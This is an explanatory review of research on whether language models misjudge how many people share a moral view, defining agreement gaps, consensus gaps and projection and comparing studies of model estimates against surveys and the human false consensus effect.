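# Do language models overestimate how much people agree with them on moral questions?

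## What would it mean for a model to overestimate agreement?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A user can ask a chatbot built on one whether something a friend did was wrong, and then ask what percentage of people would say it was. That percentage is a factual claim that a survey can check. Researchers have started comparing models' estimates with survey results, but few of these comparisons use moral questions, and even fewer report whether the estimates are too high or too low.

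*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. In one example, someone declines to pay for a brother's graduate school. Suppose a model calls the refusal wrong and estimates that 70 percent of people would agree, but only 45 percent of survey respondents do. (These figures and those in the worked example below are hypothetical.) The categorical answer "wrong" is the model's verdict, 70 percent is its stated share, and 45 percent is the observed share.

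An observed share of agreement describes a particular group of people, so the prompt should ask the model about that same group, but not all prompts do. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 144 short moral scenarios from 727 people who matched the United States population in age, gender and ethnicity, but its prompt mentioned only "a sample of human participants". For a second set of questions, on family life, the prompt did name the country and the number of respondents. A model's estimate that is accurate for a wider population could look wrong when compared with an American sample, and errors in the human data may also explain part of any gap.

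### Agreement gap, consensus gap and projection

The error in the graduate school case is either 25 points or 15, depending on what one wants to know. If the question is how far the model overstates support for its own verdict, the answer is 70 minus 45. This is the agreement gap:

*agreement gap = stated share of the model's own verdict − observed share of that verdict*

If the question is how far the model overstates the unity of the public, the model's own side drops out. The stated majority is 70 percent. The observed majority is the 55 percent who did not call the refusal wrong, so the difference is 15 points. This is the consensus gap:

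*consensus gap = stated size of the majority − observed size of the majority*

When there are only two possible verdicts, the size of the majority is the larger of their two percentages. The majority can favor either verdict, depending on the item. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), an experiment with human participants on 135 everyday dilemmas, therefore defines majority and minority separately for each dilemma. A vote against the person telling the story means something different in each story, so being in the majority is comparable across dilemmas in a way that the votes themselves are not.

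The table adds two more acts that the model also calls wrong.

| Act | Stated share | Observed share | Agreement gap | Consensus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly reading a partner's messages | 90 | 80 | +10 | +10 |
| Skipping a close friend's wedding for a concert | 85 | 60 | +25 | +25 |
| Declining to pay for a brother's graduate school | 70 | 45 | +25 | +15 |
| Mean | 81.7 | 61.7 | +20 | +16.7 |

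The two gaps are the same in the messages and wedding examples, where the model's answer matches the observed majority view and it estimates that most people share that view. They differ in the graduate school example, where the model's answer matches the minority view but it estimates that most people share it. The gaps can even have opposite signs. Suppose a model answers that eating meat is wrong and estimates that 30 percent of people agree, when the observed share is 20 percent. Its agreement gap is +10 because it overestimates support for its own answer. Its consensus gap is −10 because it estimates the majority at 70 percent when the observed majority is 80 percent. The model overestimates how many people agree with it but underestimates how much people agree with one another, so it would be misleading to report only that it "overestimates agreement."

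The consensus gap is closely related to a measure of disagreement among people who label text. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats each annotator's yes-or-no label as a weighted coin toss. If *p* is the probability of a "yes", the variance of the labels is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at an even split and falls as the majority grows. For the wedding, the observed variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and the stated variance is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. On a two-way question, then, the consensus gap is positive exactly when the stated share understates human disagreement. Neither the gap nor the variance involves the model's own verdict.

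Projection is about the model's verdict and nothing else. A person who has picked a side tends to give that side a higher share than someone on the other side would (psychologists call this the false consensus effect), and one can look for the same pattern in a model:

*projection = stated share of a verdict when the model holds it − stated share of the same verdict when the model holds the opposite*

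"Holds" here means only that the model gives the verdict when asked, or that the prompt assigns it. The prompt usually has to assign a verdict because a model seldom takes both sides of a question often enough to compare them. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, had each model play 40 college students who had to choose between writing a term paper alone and writing it in a group. GPT-4 chose to write alone all 40 times. Since there were no responses choosing the group option to compare with these, the experimenters told the model which option it had chosen and asked what share of the public would agree.

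In the graduate school case, suppose the model estimates that 70 percent of people answer "wrong" when it holds that verdict itself, and 50 percent when the prompt assigns it "acceptable". Projection is the difference, 20 points. The calculation doesn't use the observed share of 45 percent, so a model can project even when its estimates are correct. If the observed shares in the table were instead 90, 85 and 70 percent, matching the model's stated shares, each agreement gap would be zero, and so would the average. Projection on the graduate school would still be 20 points, because the model would still have said 50 percent had it held the other verdict. Its estimate would be accurate only because it happened to hold the verdict "wrong".

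A model can also have a positive agreement gap without projection. Suppose a model estimates that 70 percent of people would answer "wrong", whichever verdict it gives itself, and the observed share is 45 percent. When the model answers "wrong", its agreement gap is 25 points, but its own verdict doesn't explain the error. The error could come from something else, such as a skewed picture of the public learned from its training text. A positive agreement gap is therefore weak evidence of projection by itself.

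In experiments that assign both verdicts, the average agreement gap can be mistaken for a measure of accuracy. When the prompt assigns "acceptable" in the graduate school case, the model puts "acceptable" at 50 percent and the observed share is 55, an agreement gap of −5. Averaging that with the +25 from the other assignment gives +10, which is half the projection. If there are two verdicts, the stated shares add up to 100 and the prompt assigns each verdict equally often, the average is always half the projection. The observed share cancels out, so the average contains no information about what people answered. To learn whether a model overestimates support for its own view, one has to use the verdict it gives when none is assigned.

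### Signed and absolute error

All three quantities can be positive or negative, and the sign shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates. Most published measures drop the sign. Suppose another model also answers "wrong" on the three acts in the table but states shares of 70, 35 and 20 percent. Its agreement gaps are −10, −25 and −25, so it underestimates its support by 20 points on average, whereas the first model overestimated its support by 20. The mean absolute error, which counts every miss as positive, is 20 points for both.

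For each of 1,618 dilemmas, Russo and colleagues measure the gap between the share of people who found the act acceptable and the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable, ignoring which share was larger. The best single models had an average gap of 0.25, or 25 percentage points. That is large, but the average alone doesn't show whether the models' answers showed too much agreement, too little, or a mixture of the two.

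Distances between whole distributions also fail to show whether a model overestimates or underestimates agreement. Total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Earth mover's distance also counts how far along the scale those answers would have to move. Neither distance changes if the model's figures and the human figures are swapped. If people split 70 to 30, estimates of 90 to 10 and 50 to 50 are both 0.20 away in total variation, though the first overestimates agreement and the second underestimates it.

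Survey researchers already use a signed measure for people called the "perception gap", which is a respondent's estimate of the percentage who hold a view minus the actual percentage. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) drew on it in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* when they had both crowd workers and models estimate survey answers. They scored both by total variation distance, so their main comparison shows which estimates were closer but not the direction of the errors.

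The signed error must also measure error in estimating agreement. Dillion and colleagues ran signed tests on moral ratings from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). GPT-3.5 rated the 72 scenarios taken from earlier research as more immoral than people did, by between 0.10 and 0.66 points on average. This harsher judgment doesn't show how many people GPT-3.5 would expect to agree with it. On the same scenarios, GPT-5's ratings showed no lean in either direction because its errors cancelled out, but its mean squared error was 0.90, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly a full point.

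Errors that cancel out can hide an agreement gap in the same way. Suppose a model answers "wrong" on one item and "acceptable" on another, and for each it estimates 80 percent support for its verdict when observed support is 60 percent. A researcher who tracks the share of people answering "wrong" finds errors of +20 and −20 points, which average to zero, and concludes that there is no bias. The agreement gap is +20 points on both items. Researchers need to align errors to the model's verdict, or to each item's majority, before averaging them.

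Another problem with absolute errors is that, in practice, chance alone keeps their average above zero. Dillion and colleagues split their human raters into random halves 1,000 times and compared the two halves' mean ratings. The halves differed by 0.23 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every split, even though the groups differed only by chance. A statistically significant absolute error from a model is therefore unsurprising. Random noise in a signed gap, by contrast, tends to cancel out as the number of items grows.

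### Three ways of getting a distribution from a model

The discussion so far assumes that researchers ask the model what share of people hold a view, but in much of the literature they don't. Researchers get a distribution of answers from a model in three main ways, and they often describe the results in the same words whichever method they use.

In direct estimation, researchers ask the model to state the shares, the mean or the spread of people's answers. One of the prompts that Dillion and colleagues used describes a scenario, tells the model to imagine that human participants rated it from −4 to 4, and requests the probability of each of the nine ratings. Adding the probabilities for ratings below zero gives the model's stated share for "immoral". Where the model's own rating is also below zero, one could compare that share with the observed one. The paper instead compares the nine-way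 distributions by unsigned distances, so it does not report an agreement gap, although it has the data needed to calculate one.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and treating the answers as a simulated population. Dillion and colleagues did this 500 times per scenario, using a setting called "temperature" that lets chance vary the output. For the moral scenarios, the prompt asked for the model's own rating, so the answers show how consistent its own judgment is. If it answers "wrong" 490 times out of 500, its judgment is consistent, but it has not estimated that 98 percent of people would answer "wrong". Russo and colleagues also asked for one judgment at a time, once for each human judgment they had.

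For the family questions, the model was instead told to answer as one randomly selected participant. This prompt mentions other people, but the model still doesn't have to estimate how many of them would answer in a given way. A model could simply give the likeliest answer each time. If it estimated a 60 to 40 split, it might then give the majority answer all 500 times. The simulated population would be unanimous, even though the model would have stated a share of 60 percent if asked for one.

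Researchers can avoid repeating the question by using token probabilities. Before a model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token it might write, and a researcher with access to these numbers can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these probabilities are usually concentrated on a few answers much more than human opinion is, and uses stated shares for its own comparisons.

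Meister and colleagues tested the difference with a biased coin. They told the model the coin's chance of heads and had it simulate a flip. Even though the prompt gave the chance, the model's probabilities on "H" and "T" were far from it. The results were much closer when the model stated the chances in words or wrote out 30 flips in a single reply. (The 30-flip reply gives individual answers, as repeated sampling does, but each answer can depend on the earlier ones.) The method also mattered on survey questions. GPT-4's token probabilities had an average total variation distance of 0.55 from the survey answers, worse than the 0.36 from giving every option an equal share, while the shares it stated had a distance of 0.23. Someone who took the token probabilities as GPT-4's estimate of public opinion would have badly misjudged that estimate.

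Of the three methods, only direct estimation has the model state what share of people it expects to give each answer. Measuring agreement gaps, consensus gaps and projection requires that stated share, so the other two methods provide only indirect evidence about them.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked people and 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether they thought most other people would. The statements concern common sense, not morality, but the format would suit moral statements because it separates a model's own view from its prediction of other people's views. For example, 12 of 21 people (57 percent) agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement but correctly predicted that most people would agree. However,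 a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how large a majority the model expects, since "yes" is correct whether 57 or 97 percent of people agree.

Nguyen and colleagues also treat the models' token probabilities on both questions as shares of a simulated population. On the question about others, a 98 percent probability of "yes" means that the model is nearly certain to answer that a majority agrees, not that 98 percent of people agree. The same mistake is possible with the human answers. Of the people who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89 percent agreed, and 100 percent expected most others to agree. Subtracting 89 from 100 gives an apparent overestimate of 11 points, even though everyone correctly predicted that most others would agree.

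## When a model is asked how many people would agree, how close is its answer?

Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate how Americans had rated 144 moral scenarios. Its estimates misplaced about 27 of every 100 answers on average, compared with 54 when they repeatedly sampled GPT-5's own ratings instead. Asking for the distribution directly was clearly more accurate, but the error was still large. The published results don't show whether GPT-5 overestimated or underestimated agreement.

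Dillion and colleagues took half of the scenarios from earlier research and made the other half by rewriting each one, changing features such as how much harm an act caused or whether the person intended it. The models were unlikely to have seen the rewritten versions in training. The researchers tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5) and Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

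### Five ways to estimate the same answers

For repeated sampling, the experimenters collected 500 of each model's own ratings per scenario. They compared this baseline with four kinds of direct estimation:

- Shares: the model states the share of people who would pick each of the nine ratings from −4 to 4.
- Mean and spread: the model states the average rating and the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the average. The experimenters then draw 1,000 ratings from a bell curve with those two values, cut off at the ends of the scale.
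- Mean, spread and shape: the model also states whether the ratings lean to one side, how common extreme ratings are, and whether there are two peaks.
- Blend: the experimenters average the distribution from the stated shares with the one from the mean and spread.

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the average total variation distance, which is the proportion of misplaced answers. The figure in brackets is the average earth mover's distance, in points on the scale.

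| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 (1.43) | 0.61 (1.18) | 0.54 (1.10) | 0.63 (1.16) |
| Shares | 0.47 (1.61) | 0.38 (1.13) | 0.27 (0.61) | 0.55 (1.92) |
| Mean and spread | 0.32 (0.72) | 0.34 (0.79) | 0.30 (0.65) | 0.37 (1.02) |
| Mean, spread and shape | 0.46 (0.82) | 0.46 (1.00) | 0.40 (0.74) | 0.43 (0.86) |
| Blend | 0.35 (1.03) | 0.31 (0.81) | 0.27 (0.61) | 0.39 (1.15) |

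By total variation distance, every direct method came closer to the human answers than repeated sampling did, for every model. But by earth mover's distance, the shares that GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B stated were further from the human answers than their repeated ratings were. Dividing earth mover's distance by total variation distance gives the average distance by which answers were misplaced. GPT-3.5's stated shares misplaced fewer answers than its repeated ratings did (47 percent versus 65 percent), but by more on average (3.4 points versus 2.2). An error of 3.4 points is enough to move a rating of −2 to the moral side of the scale.

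Qwen-3-32B also gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. On the 73 scenarios where all five methods produced a usable result, its earth mover's distance was 1.10 for repeated sampling, 1.14 for the mean and spread, and 1.35 for the blend. Only the method that added shape did better than repeated sampling, at 0.91. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were therefore the only models for which every form of direct estimation did better than repeated sampling on both measures.

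For GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B, a bell curve defined by two numbers matched the public better than a list of nine probabilities did. This is a little surprising, because a single bell curve can't represent a public divided into two camps. These models may have been bad at producing a consistent list of nine probabilities. GPT-5 did not have this problem, and its stated shares were as accurate as the blend.

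GPT-5's estimated shares were less accurate on the rewritten scenarios, with a total variation distance of 0.31 against 0.27 overall. That implies about 0.23 on the older ones. The older scenarios, or discussions of them, may have been in GPT-5's training text, or people's reactions to them may be easier to predict. Repeated sampling showed almost no such difference (0.53 on the rewritten scenarios and 0.54 overall).

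These distances have no sign, but they limit how large the signed gaps can be. For any set of answers, such as all ratings below zero, the stated and observed shares can't differ by more than the total variation distance. GPT-5's stated share for "immoral" was therefore off by at most 27 points on average, so its average agreement gap and average consensus gap must both be between −27 and +27 points. The gaps could be much smaller, because the distance also goes up when GPT-5 expects a person to answer −4 and the person answers −3, which is still on the expected side.

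Dillion and colleagues also report correlations of .93 to .97 between the models' moral ratings and the average human ratings. The models were giving their own judgments rather than predicting people's answers, and the correlations don't measure how much people disagreed. An average of −1 could mean that everyone answered −1, or that 60 percent answered −3 and 40 percent answered +2.

### Family values in 32 countries

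The second dataset comes from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions of representative national samples. Dillion and colleagues picked 38 questions on family and gender roles, 36 of which have a fixed list of answers. They tested GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

They tried a sixth method with Llama. They gave it the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 500 real respondents per country and had it answer as each of them. The table shows the average total variation distance on the 36 questions when answers from all 32 countries are pooled.

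| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Shares | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Mean and spread | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Mean, spread and shape | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Blend | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Answering as real respondents | – | 0.37 |

For the pooled answers on family values, direct estimation was always the most accurate method. GPT-4.1's estimated shares misplaced 13 percent of answers, about half of GPT-5's error on the moral scenarios. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is a better judge of public opinion or that family values are an easier subject, because the data also differed. The pooled sample had about 45,000 people, so chance distorts the observed shares very little, and the questions typically had fewer possible answers than the nine-point moral scale, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. GPT-4.1's error was usually larger when its estimates were compared with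 single countries. For the United States, it was 0.20 even with the blend, the best method there by earth mover's distance.

The survey organization published these data in August 2025, after both models' training had ended, so neither model could have memorized them. But this was the fifth round of the same survey module, and results from earlier rounds may have been in the models' training data. A model trained on people's answers to similar questions from ten years ago can make good estimates even if it has learned little about moral opinion in general. Those earlier answers would help less with a new dilemma that a user describes in a chat.

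For these questions the researchers also asked the models directly for the average answer. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the observed country averages at .60, and Llama's at .50. GPT-4.1's estimates were too high by 0.07 points on average. On the example scale in the prompts, a higher number means more disagreement with the statement, so this error doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 expected more people to share its view.

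### Do models know which questions divide people?

A model could get individual shares wrong and still identify which scenarios people disagree about. To test this, Dillion and colleagues asked the three OpenAI models to estimate the standard deviation of the human ratings for each scenario. The actual standard deviation averaged 1.32 points for the older scenarios and 1.37 for the rewritten ones.

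The estimates correlated with the true spread at .32 for GPT-3.5, .35 for GPT-4o-mini and .53 for GPT-5. GPT-3.5's estimates therefore account for 10 percent of the variation in the true spread, and GPT-5's for 28 percent. The models did about as well when they rated the expected variation from 1 to 7, with correlations of .41 to .49. Their estimates are thus a rough guide to which scenarios are contested. The prompt had each model rate the scenario before estimating the spread, so the model's own rating may have influenced its estimate.

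A correlation can't show whether the estimates are too low. If a model always stated half the true spread, the correlation would be perfect even though the model greatly understated disagreement. Comparing the models' average estimate with the human average would help, but the paper doesn't give that comparison.

The paper gives regression slopes but doesn't state which variable was the outcome. The figures make sense only if it was the human spread. For GPT-5's ratings from 1 to 7, the slope is 0.08. If those ratings were the outcome, one extra point of human spread would raise them by less than a tenth of a point, so the whole-number ratings would be nearly identical for every scenario.

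With the human spread as the outcome, dividing the correlation by the slope shows how much a model's estimates vary relative to the true values. Dillion and colleagues do not report these ratios, which are calculated here from rounded coefficients. For GPT-5 the ratio is .53/.28, or about 1.9, so its estimates varied nearly twice as much across scenarios as the true spread did. The ratio is about 1.4 for GPT-3.5 and 1.0 for GPT-4o-mini.

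GPT-5's estimates therefore exaggerate the differences between scenarios. When it estimates a spread one point higher for one scenario than for another, the true difference is only 0.28 points on average. Suppose its estimates are right on average, at 1.35. Where it estimates 0.85, implying that people mostly agree, the true spread would average 1.21, so it would understate disagreement. Where it estimates 1.85, implying that the scenario is contested, the true spread would average 1.49, so it would overstate disagreement.

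On average, GPT-5's estimates rose by one point for each additional point of true spread. This rate is the squared correlation divided by the slope, which is 1.0 for GPT-5. Its estimates were often too high or too low, but the errors didn't lean one way on clear scenarios and the other way on contested ones. The result above therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 overstates disagreement on contested scenarios.

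The same calculation gives slopes of 0.45 for GPT-3.5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini, meaning their estimates of disagreement rose less than half as fast as actual disagreement did. Both models therefore understated disagreement on contested scenarios relative to their estimates for clear ones. Chance variation in the human data would also flatten these slopes, so the models' errors may explain only part of the shortfall.

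### From spread to a consensus gap

An error in the estimated spread of ratings changes the expected size of the majority. Suppose the average rating of an act is −1, mildly immoral, and the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.37, the human average for the rewritten scenarios. About 77 percent of people then rate the act below zero, on the "wrong" side. A model that predicts the correct average but a standard deviation of 0.70 would expect about 92 percent there, a consensus gap of more than 15 points.

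The effect of a given error in spread depends on the average rating. The table shows the same calculation for other averages, again with a true spread of 1.37 and a hypothetical estimate of 0.70.

| Average rating | True % below zero | Estimated % below zero | Consensus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 64.2 | 76.2 | +12.0 |
| −1 | 76.7 | 92.3 | +15.6 |
| −2 | 92.8 | 99.8 | +7.0 |
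| −3 | 98.6 | 100.0 | +1.4 |

A model that predicts too narrow a spread of opinion overstates the majority most when people generally lean one way but a substantial minority does not. It would describe a view held by three-quarters of people as nearly universal. The overstatement is smaller when nearly everyone condemns the act, because there is little room to overstate the majority, and when opinion is evenly balanced, because a narrower curve still has half of its area on each side.

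The exaggerated differences in GPT-5's estimates of spread have smaller effects. With an average rating of −1, a stated spread of 0.85 and a true spread of 1.21 give a consensus gap of about +8 points, while a stated spread of 1.85 and a true spread of 1.49 give a gap of about −4. These figures still assume that GPT-5's estimates of spread are right on average. If they are generally too low, more of the gaps would be positive.

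A model can estimate the spread correctly and still show a consensus gap. If it puts the average at −1.5 when the true average is −1, its estimates imply that 86 percent of people are below zero instead of 77. The bell curve is also only an approximation. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of people answer −3 and 40 percent answer +2, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 2.45. A bell curve with those values has 66 percent of its area below zero, so calculating the majority this way gives a figure 6 points too high even when the model's estimates of both numbers are exact. On questions that split people into camps, asking the model for the share of people on each side is safer.

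### Does a model's confidence help?

Dillion and colleagues had the three OpenAI models rate their confidence in their own moral judgments from 1 to 7. Confidence tended to be lower on scenarios where people disagreed more, with correlations of −.22 for GPT-3.5, −.32 for GPT-4o-mini and −.44 for GPT-5.

But the models' confidence did not reliably predict their errors. Higher confidence went with slightly smaller errors in predicting the average human rating for GPT-3.5 (−.21) and slightly larger ones for GPT-4o-mini (.20). For GPT-5 there was no relationship (−.02). Results on the family questions were also mixed. Across the pooled answers, higher confidence went with more accurate estimates of the average for Llama and less accurate ones for GPT-4.1.

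GPT-5's confidence was more useful for judging the accuracy of its stated shares. When it was more confident, its shares were closer to the human answers (confidence had a correlation of −.39 with total variation distance). The relationship was again reversed for GPT-3.5 (.28) and absent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5's result may simply mean that contested scenarios are harder to predict and that GPT-5 is less confident about them. Even so, a low confidence rating is some reason to doubt the percentages from GPT-5, but not those from the two older models.

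### Other surveys and a human baseline

Asking models to state the shares also gave more accurate results in earlier research on general opinion surveys. Meister and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on political and social questions and on people's interest in books. Claude 3 Opus's stated shares were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Every model did worse when it instead wrote out 30 simulated answers in a single reply, with the error rising by 9 percent for GPT-3.5 and by 44 percent for Opus.

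*Sample What You Say* (2026) shows that further training can narrow the gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it. The researchers put the target probabilities in the prompt and trained small models to produce answers in those proportions, which worked better than the best prompting method they tried. Since the prompt already contained the correct probabilities, this tests only whether a model can sample from them. The training wouldn't improve a model's knowledge of what people think.

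Meister and colleagues also gave people the same task. Crowd workers estimated how groups such as Democrats or women would answer, and their estimates were an average distance of 0.25 from the real answers. On the same questions, the average distance was 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for GPT-3.5, so the best models were a little more accurate than people. Meister and colleagues didn't find this very reassuring, because people are known to be bad at guessing the opinions of the other political side, and no one would replace a survey with such guesses.

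Some of the questions were about morality. One asked Americans whether a person has to believe in God to be good and moral, and 54.8 percent of respondents called such belief important. A model could identify that majority answer and still fail to predict that almost half the public disagrees. Another asked whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, and 67 percent of people in Japan and 1 percent in Pakistan said it was. But the published scores average over all topics, so they don't show how well the models did on moral questions.

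*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* has the widest coverage, with 144 questions from the World Values Survey and respondents in 66 countries. Each model estimated the share of respondents who chose each answer, and its estimates were scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The score is based on the earth mover's distance between the estimated and actual shares, divided by the length of the answer scale. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, so its estimates were off by an average of about 14 percent of the scale's length, or 0.4 of a step on a question with four ordered answers. On the same measure, GPT-5's estimates for Dillion and colleagues' moral scenarios were off by about 8 percent.

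The two studies asked for different things, which may explain much of the difference in their results. The standard prompt in the World Values Survey study asked how "humans" may respond, and the study compared that one answer with the results from every country, though no single answer could fit them all. When the prompt told GPT-5 to answer as people from a particular country, its score rose from 0.883 to 0.913 for Germany and from 0.835 to 0.895 for China. Some of the apparent error in the standard scores therefore comes from the prompt not specifying a country.

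The average of all the countries' answers also served as a baseline. For most countries, it was closer to the real answers than the standard estimate from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was. GPT-3.5 and two other models didn't beat it for any country. The baseline had the advantage of using the survey data, but it shows that a score of 0.86 is less impressive than it sounds, because a fixed guess that ignores differences between countries can also score well.

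Shuffling the answer options and varying the example answers in the prompt had little effect on these scores. Across countries, the new scores correlated with the original ones at .97 or higher, so a model fits much the same countries well or badly whichever of these prompts is used. The share a model states for a single question could still change considerably.

### Evidence on the direction of the error

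All three studies score the estimated distributions by their distance from the observed ones, which doesn't show the direction of the errors. Dillion and colleagues report signed errors only for averages, and the supplement to their paper adds more distances. They plot the estimated and observed distributions for the first four rewritten scenarios and the first four family questions, which are too few to show a general tendency. To find out whether models overstate the size of majorities, we have to look at studies of related questions.

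*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) used language models to simulate respondents to a large American election survey from 2020 and found that the models consistently overstated how common the main opinion was within a social group. The simulated answers therefore had a positive consensus gap. This makes a positive gap in the shares that models state more plausible, but the study didn't measure that gap. The coin and survey experiments of Meister and colleagues show that a model's simulated answers can be far from the shares it would state.

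*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) uses "consensus" to mean agreement among the models themselves. Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with a model that started from that person's answer. In two follow-up analyses, the model groups ended in full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. The models weren't estimating how many people would agree, and the puzzle wasn't a moral one.

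An estimate can also be misread if it is unclear whether it describes people's own views or what they think others' views are. According to *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), a large majority of people worldwide are willing to give up part of their income for climate action, but people believe that only 43 percent are. The paper uses survey data from 125 countries to test whether models can predict this kind of mistaken belief. A model that answered "43 percent" would correctly report the belief but underestimate how many people are willing to contribute. A prompt about "how people see this issue" could get either the perceived share or the actual one, so a prompt meant to measure the agreement gap has to ask for the share who actually hold the view.

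*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) comes closest to measuring a signed agreement gap, though its experiment had no human respondents. Copies of a language model discussed a policy as a group. The experimenters set up the group so that 80 percent of its members privately opposed the policy, but many went along with it in the discussion. They then asked each opponent privately what percentage of the group shared its opposition. The average estimate was 66 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 49 percent for GPT-4o and 42 percent for Kimi-K2.7. These models therefore underestimated how many others agreed with them, with agreement gaps of −14, −31 and −38 points.

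The figure for Kimi-K2.7 is doubtful because the same table reports that only 0.1 percent of its estimates were below 50 percent, which is impossible if they averaged 42. The results for the other two models are consistent, but the opponents had just been shown others publicly supporting the policy. The opponents' low estimates therefore show how a model responds to misleading evidence about a small group. A user who asks a chatbot about a moral dilemma usually gives it no such evidence, so the chatbot has to rely on what it learned about people's opinions in training.

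## Does a model assume that people share its own view?

People tend to project their own choices onto others. In a 2024 experiment, four language models often did the same after the experimenters told each model which option it had chosen. The effect ranged from zero to 40 percentage points, depending on the model and the story. Most of the stories were not about morality, and the evidence on newer models is indirect.

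### The false consensus effect in people

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories. In one, a shopper tells a stranger that they like a supermarket. The stranger reveals that a crew has filmed the conversation and asks the shopper to sign a release letting the supermarket use the film in a commercial. Eighty students read this story and estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said what they would do themselves.

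Fifty-three of the 80 students (66 percent) said they would sign. On average, they estimated that 75.6 percent of their peers would sign, while the students who would refuse estimated 57.3 percent, so projection was 18.3 points. Both groups overestimated support for their own choice by about 9 points. The students who would refuse expected about 43 percent of their peers to refuse, but 34 percent said they would.

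In the other stories, students chose between writing a term paper alone or in a group, between paying a speeding fine and contesting it, and between two sides of a referendum on the space program. The table gives the percentages for one option in each story. The last two columns, calculated here from the published figures, show how far each group overestimated support for its own choice.

| Option | Observed share | Estimate by those who chose it | Estimate by the others | Projection | Agreement gap of those who chose it | Agreement gap of the others |
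|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 18.3 | +9 | +9 |
| Write the paper alone | 80 | 67.4 | 45.9 | 21.5 | −13 | +34 |
| Pay the fine | 46 | 71.8 | 51.7 | 20.1 | +26 | −5 |
| Vote for a space cutback | 40 | 47.9 | 39.0 | 8.9 | +8 | +1 |

Projection was positive in all four stories, but not every agreement gap was. Projection was largest in the term paper story, yet the average student there underestimated support for their own choice by about 3 points. The 80 percent of students who would write the paper alone expected only 67 percent to agree with them, and they were a large enough majority to make the average gap negative.

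Ross and colleagues claim only that people who hold a view or make a choice think it is more common than other people think it is. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would do the same, but still considers it less unusual than others do. Popular definitions tend to leave out this comparison. FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, an entry in a teaching resource, describes the effect as overestimating how many others share one's views.

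The effect extends beyond hypothetical choices. In a second study, 80 students placed themselves in one of two categories on 34 usable items about their habits, fears and expectations, and estimated how many college students belonged to each. On 32 of the items, students who placed themselves in a category estimated it to be more common than the other students did, though many differences were small.

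### Is a person's own choice evidence?

If all the students had ignored their own choices, the signers and refusers should have given about the same estimate on average. When the two averages differ, at least one must be wrong, and early researchers took the difference as a sign of irrationality. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about what other people choose. Krueger and Clement summarize his argument in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994) and test how much of such differences it can explain.

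Suppose a student has no idea what share *p* of their peers would sign, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The student then notices that they would sign themselves. This is more likely to happen in a population where many people sign, so high values of *p* become more probable. The chance that a randomly chosen person signs is *p*, so the new probability density is proportional to *p*. It has to integrate to 1, which makes it 2*p*. The best estimate is the average of *p* under this density:

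*∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3*

By the same reasoning, a student who would refuse should estimate that 1/3 would sign. Two students who start with the same beliefs and reason correctly can therefore end up 33 points apart, more than the 9 to 22 points that Ross and colleagues found.

Real students know something about their peers, so their own choice should count for less. Suppose their prior knowledge is equivalent to *n* observations, where complete ignorance counts as two. The justified difference between signers' and refusers' estimates is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is 33 points when *n* is 2, about 18 points when *n* is 4.5, and 1 point when *n* is 99. The supermarket result would be reasonable for students whose knowledge was equivalent to four or five observations, but not for students who knew their peers well, so we can't tell from the size of the difference alone whether it is a mistake.

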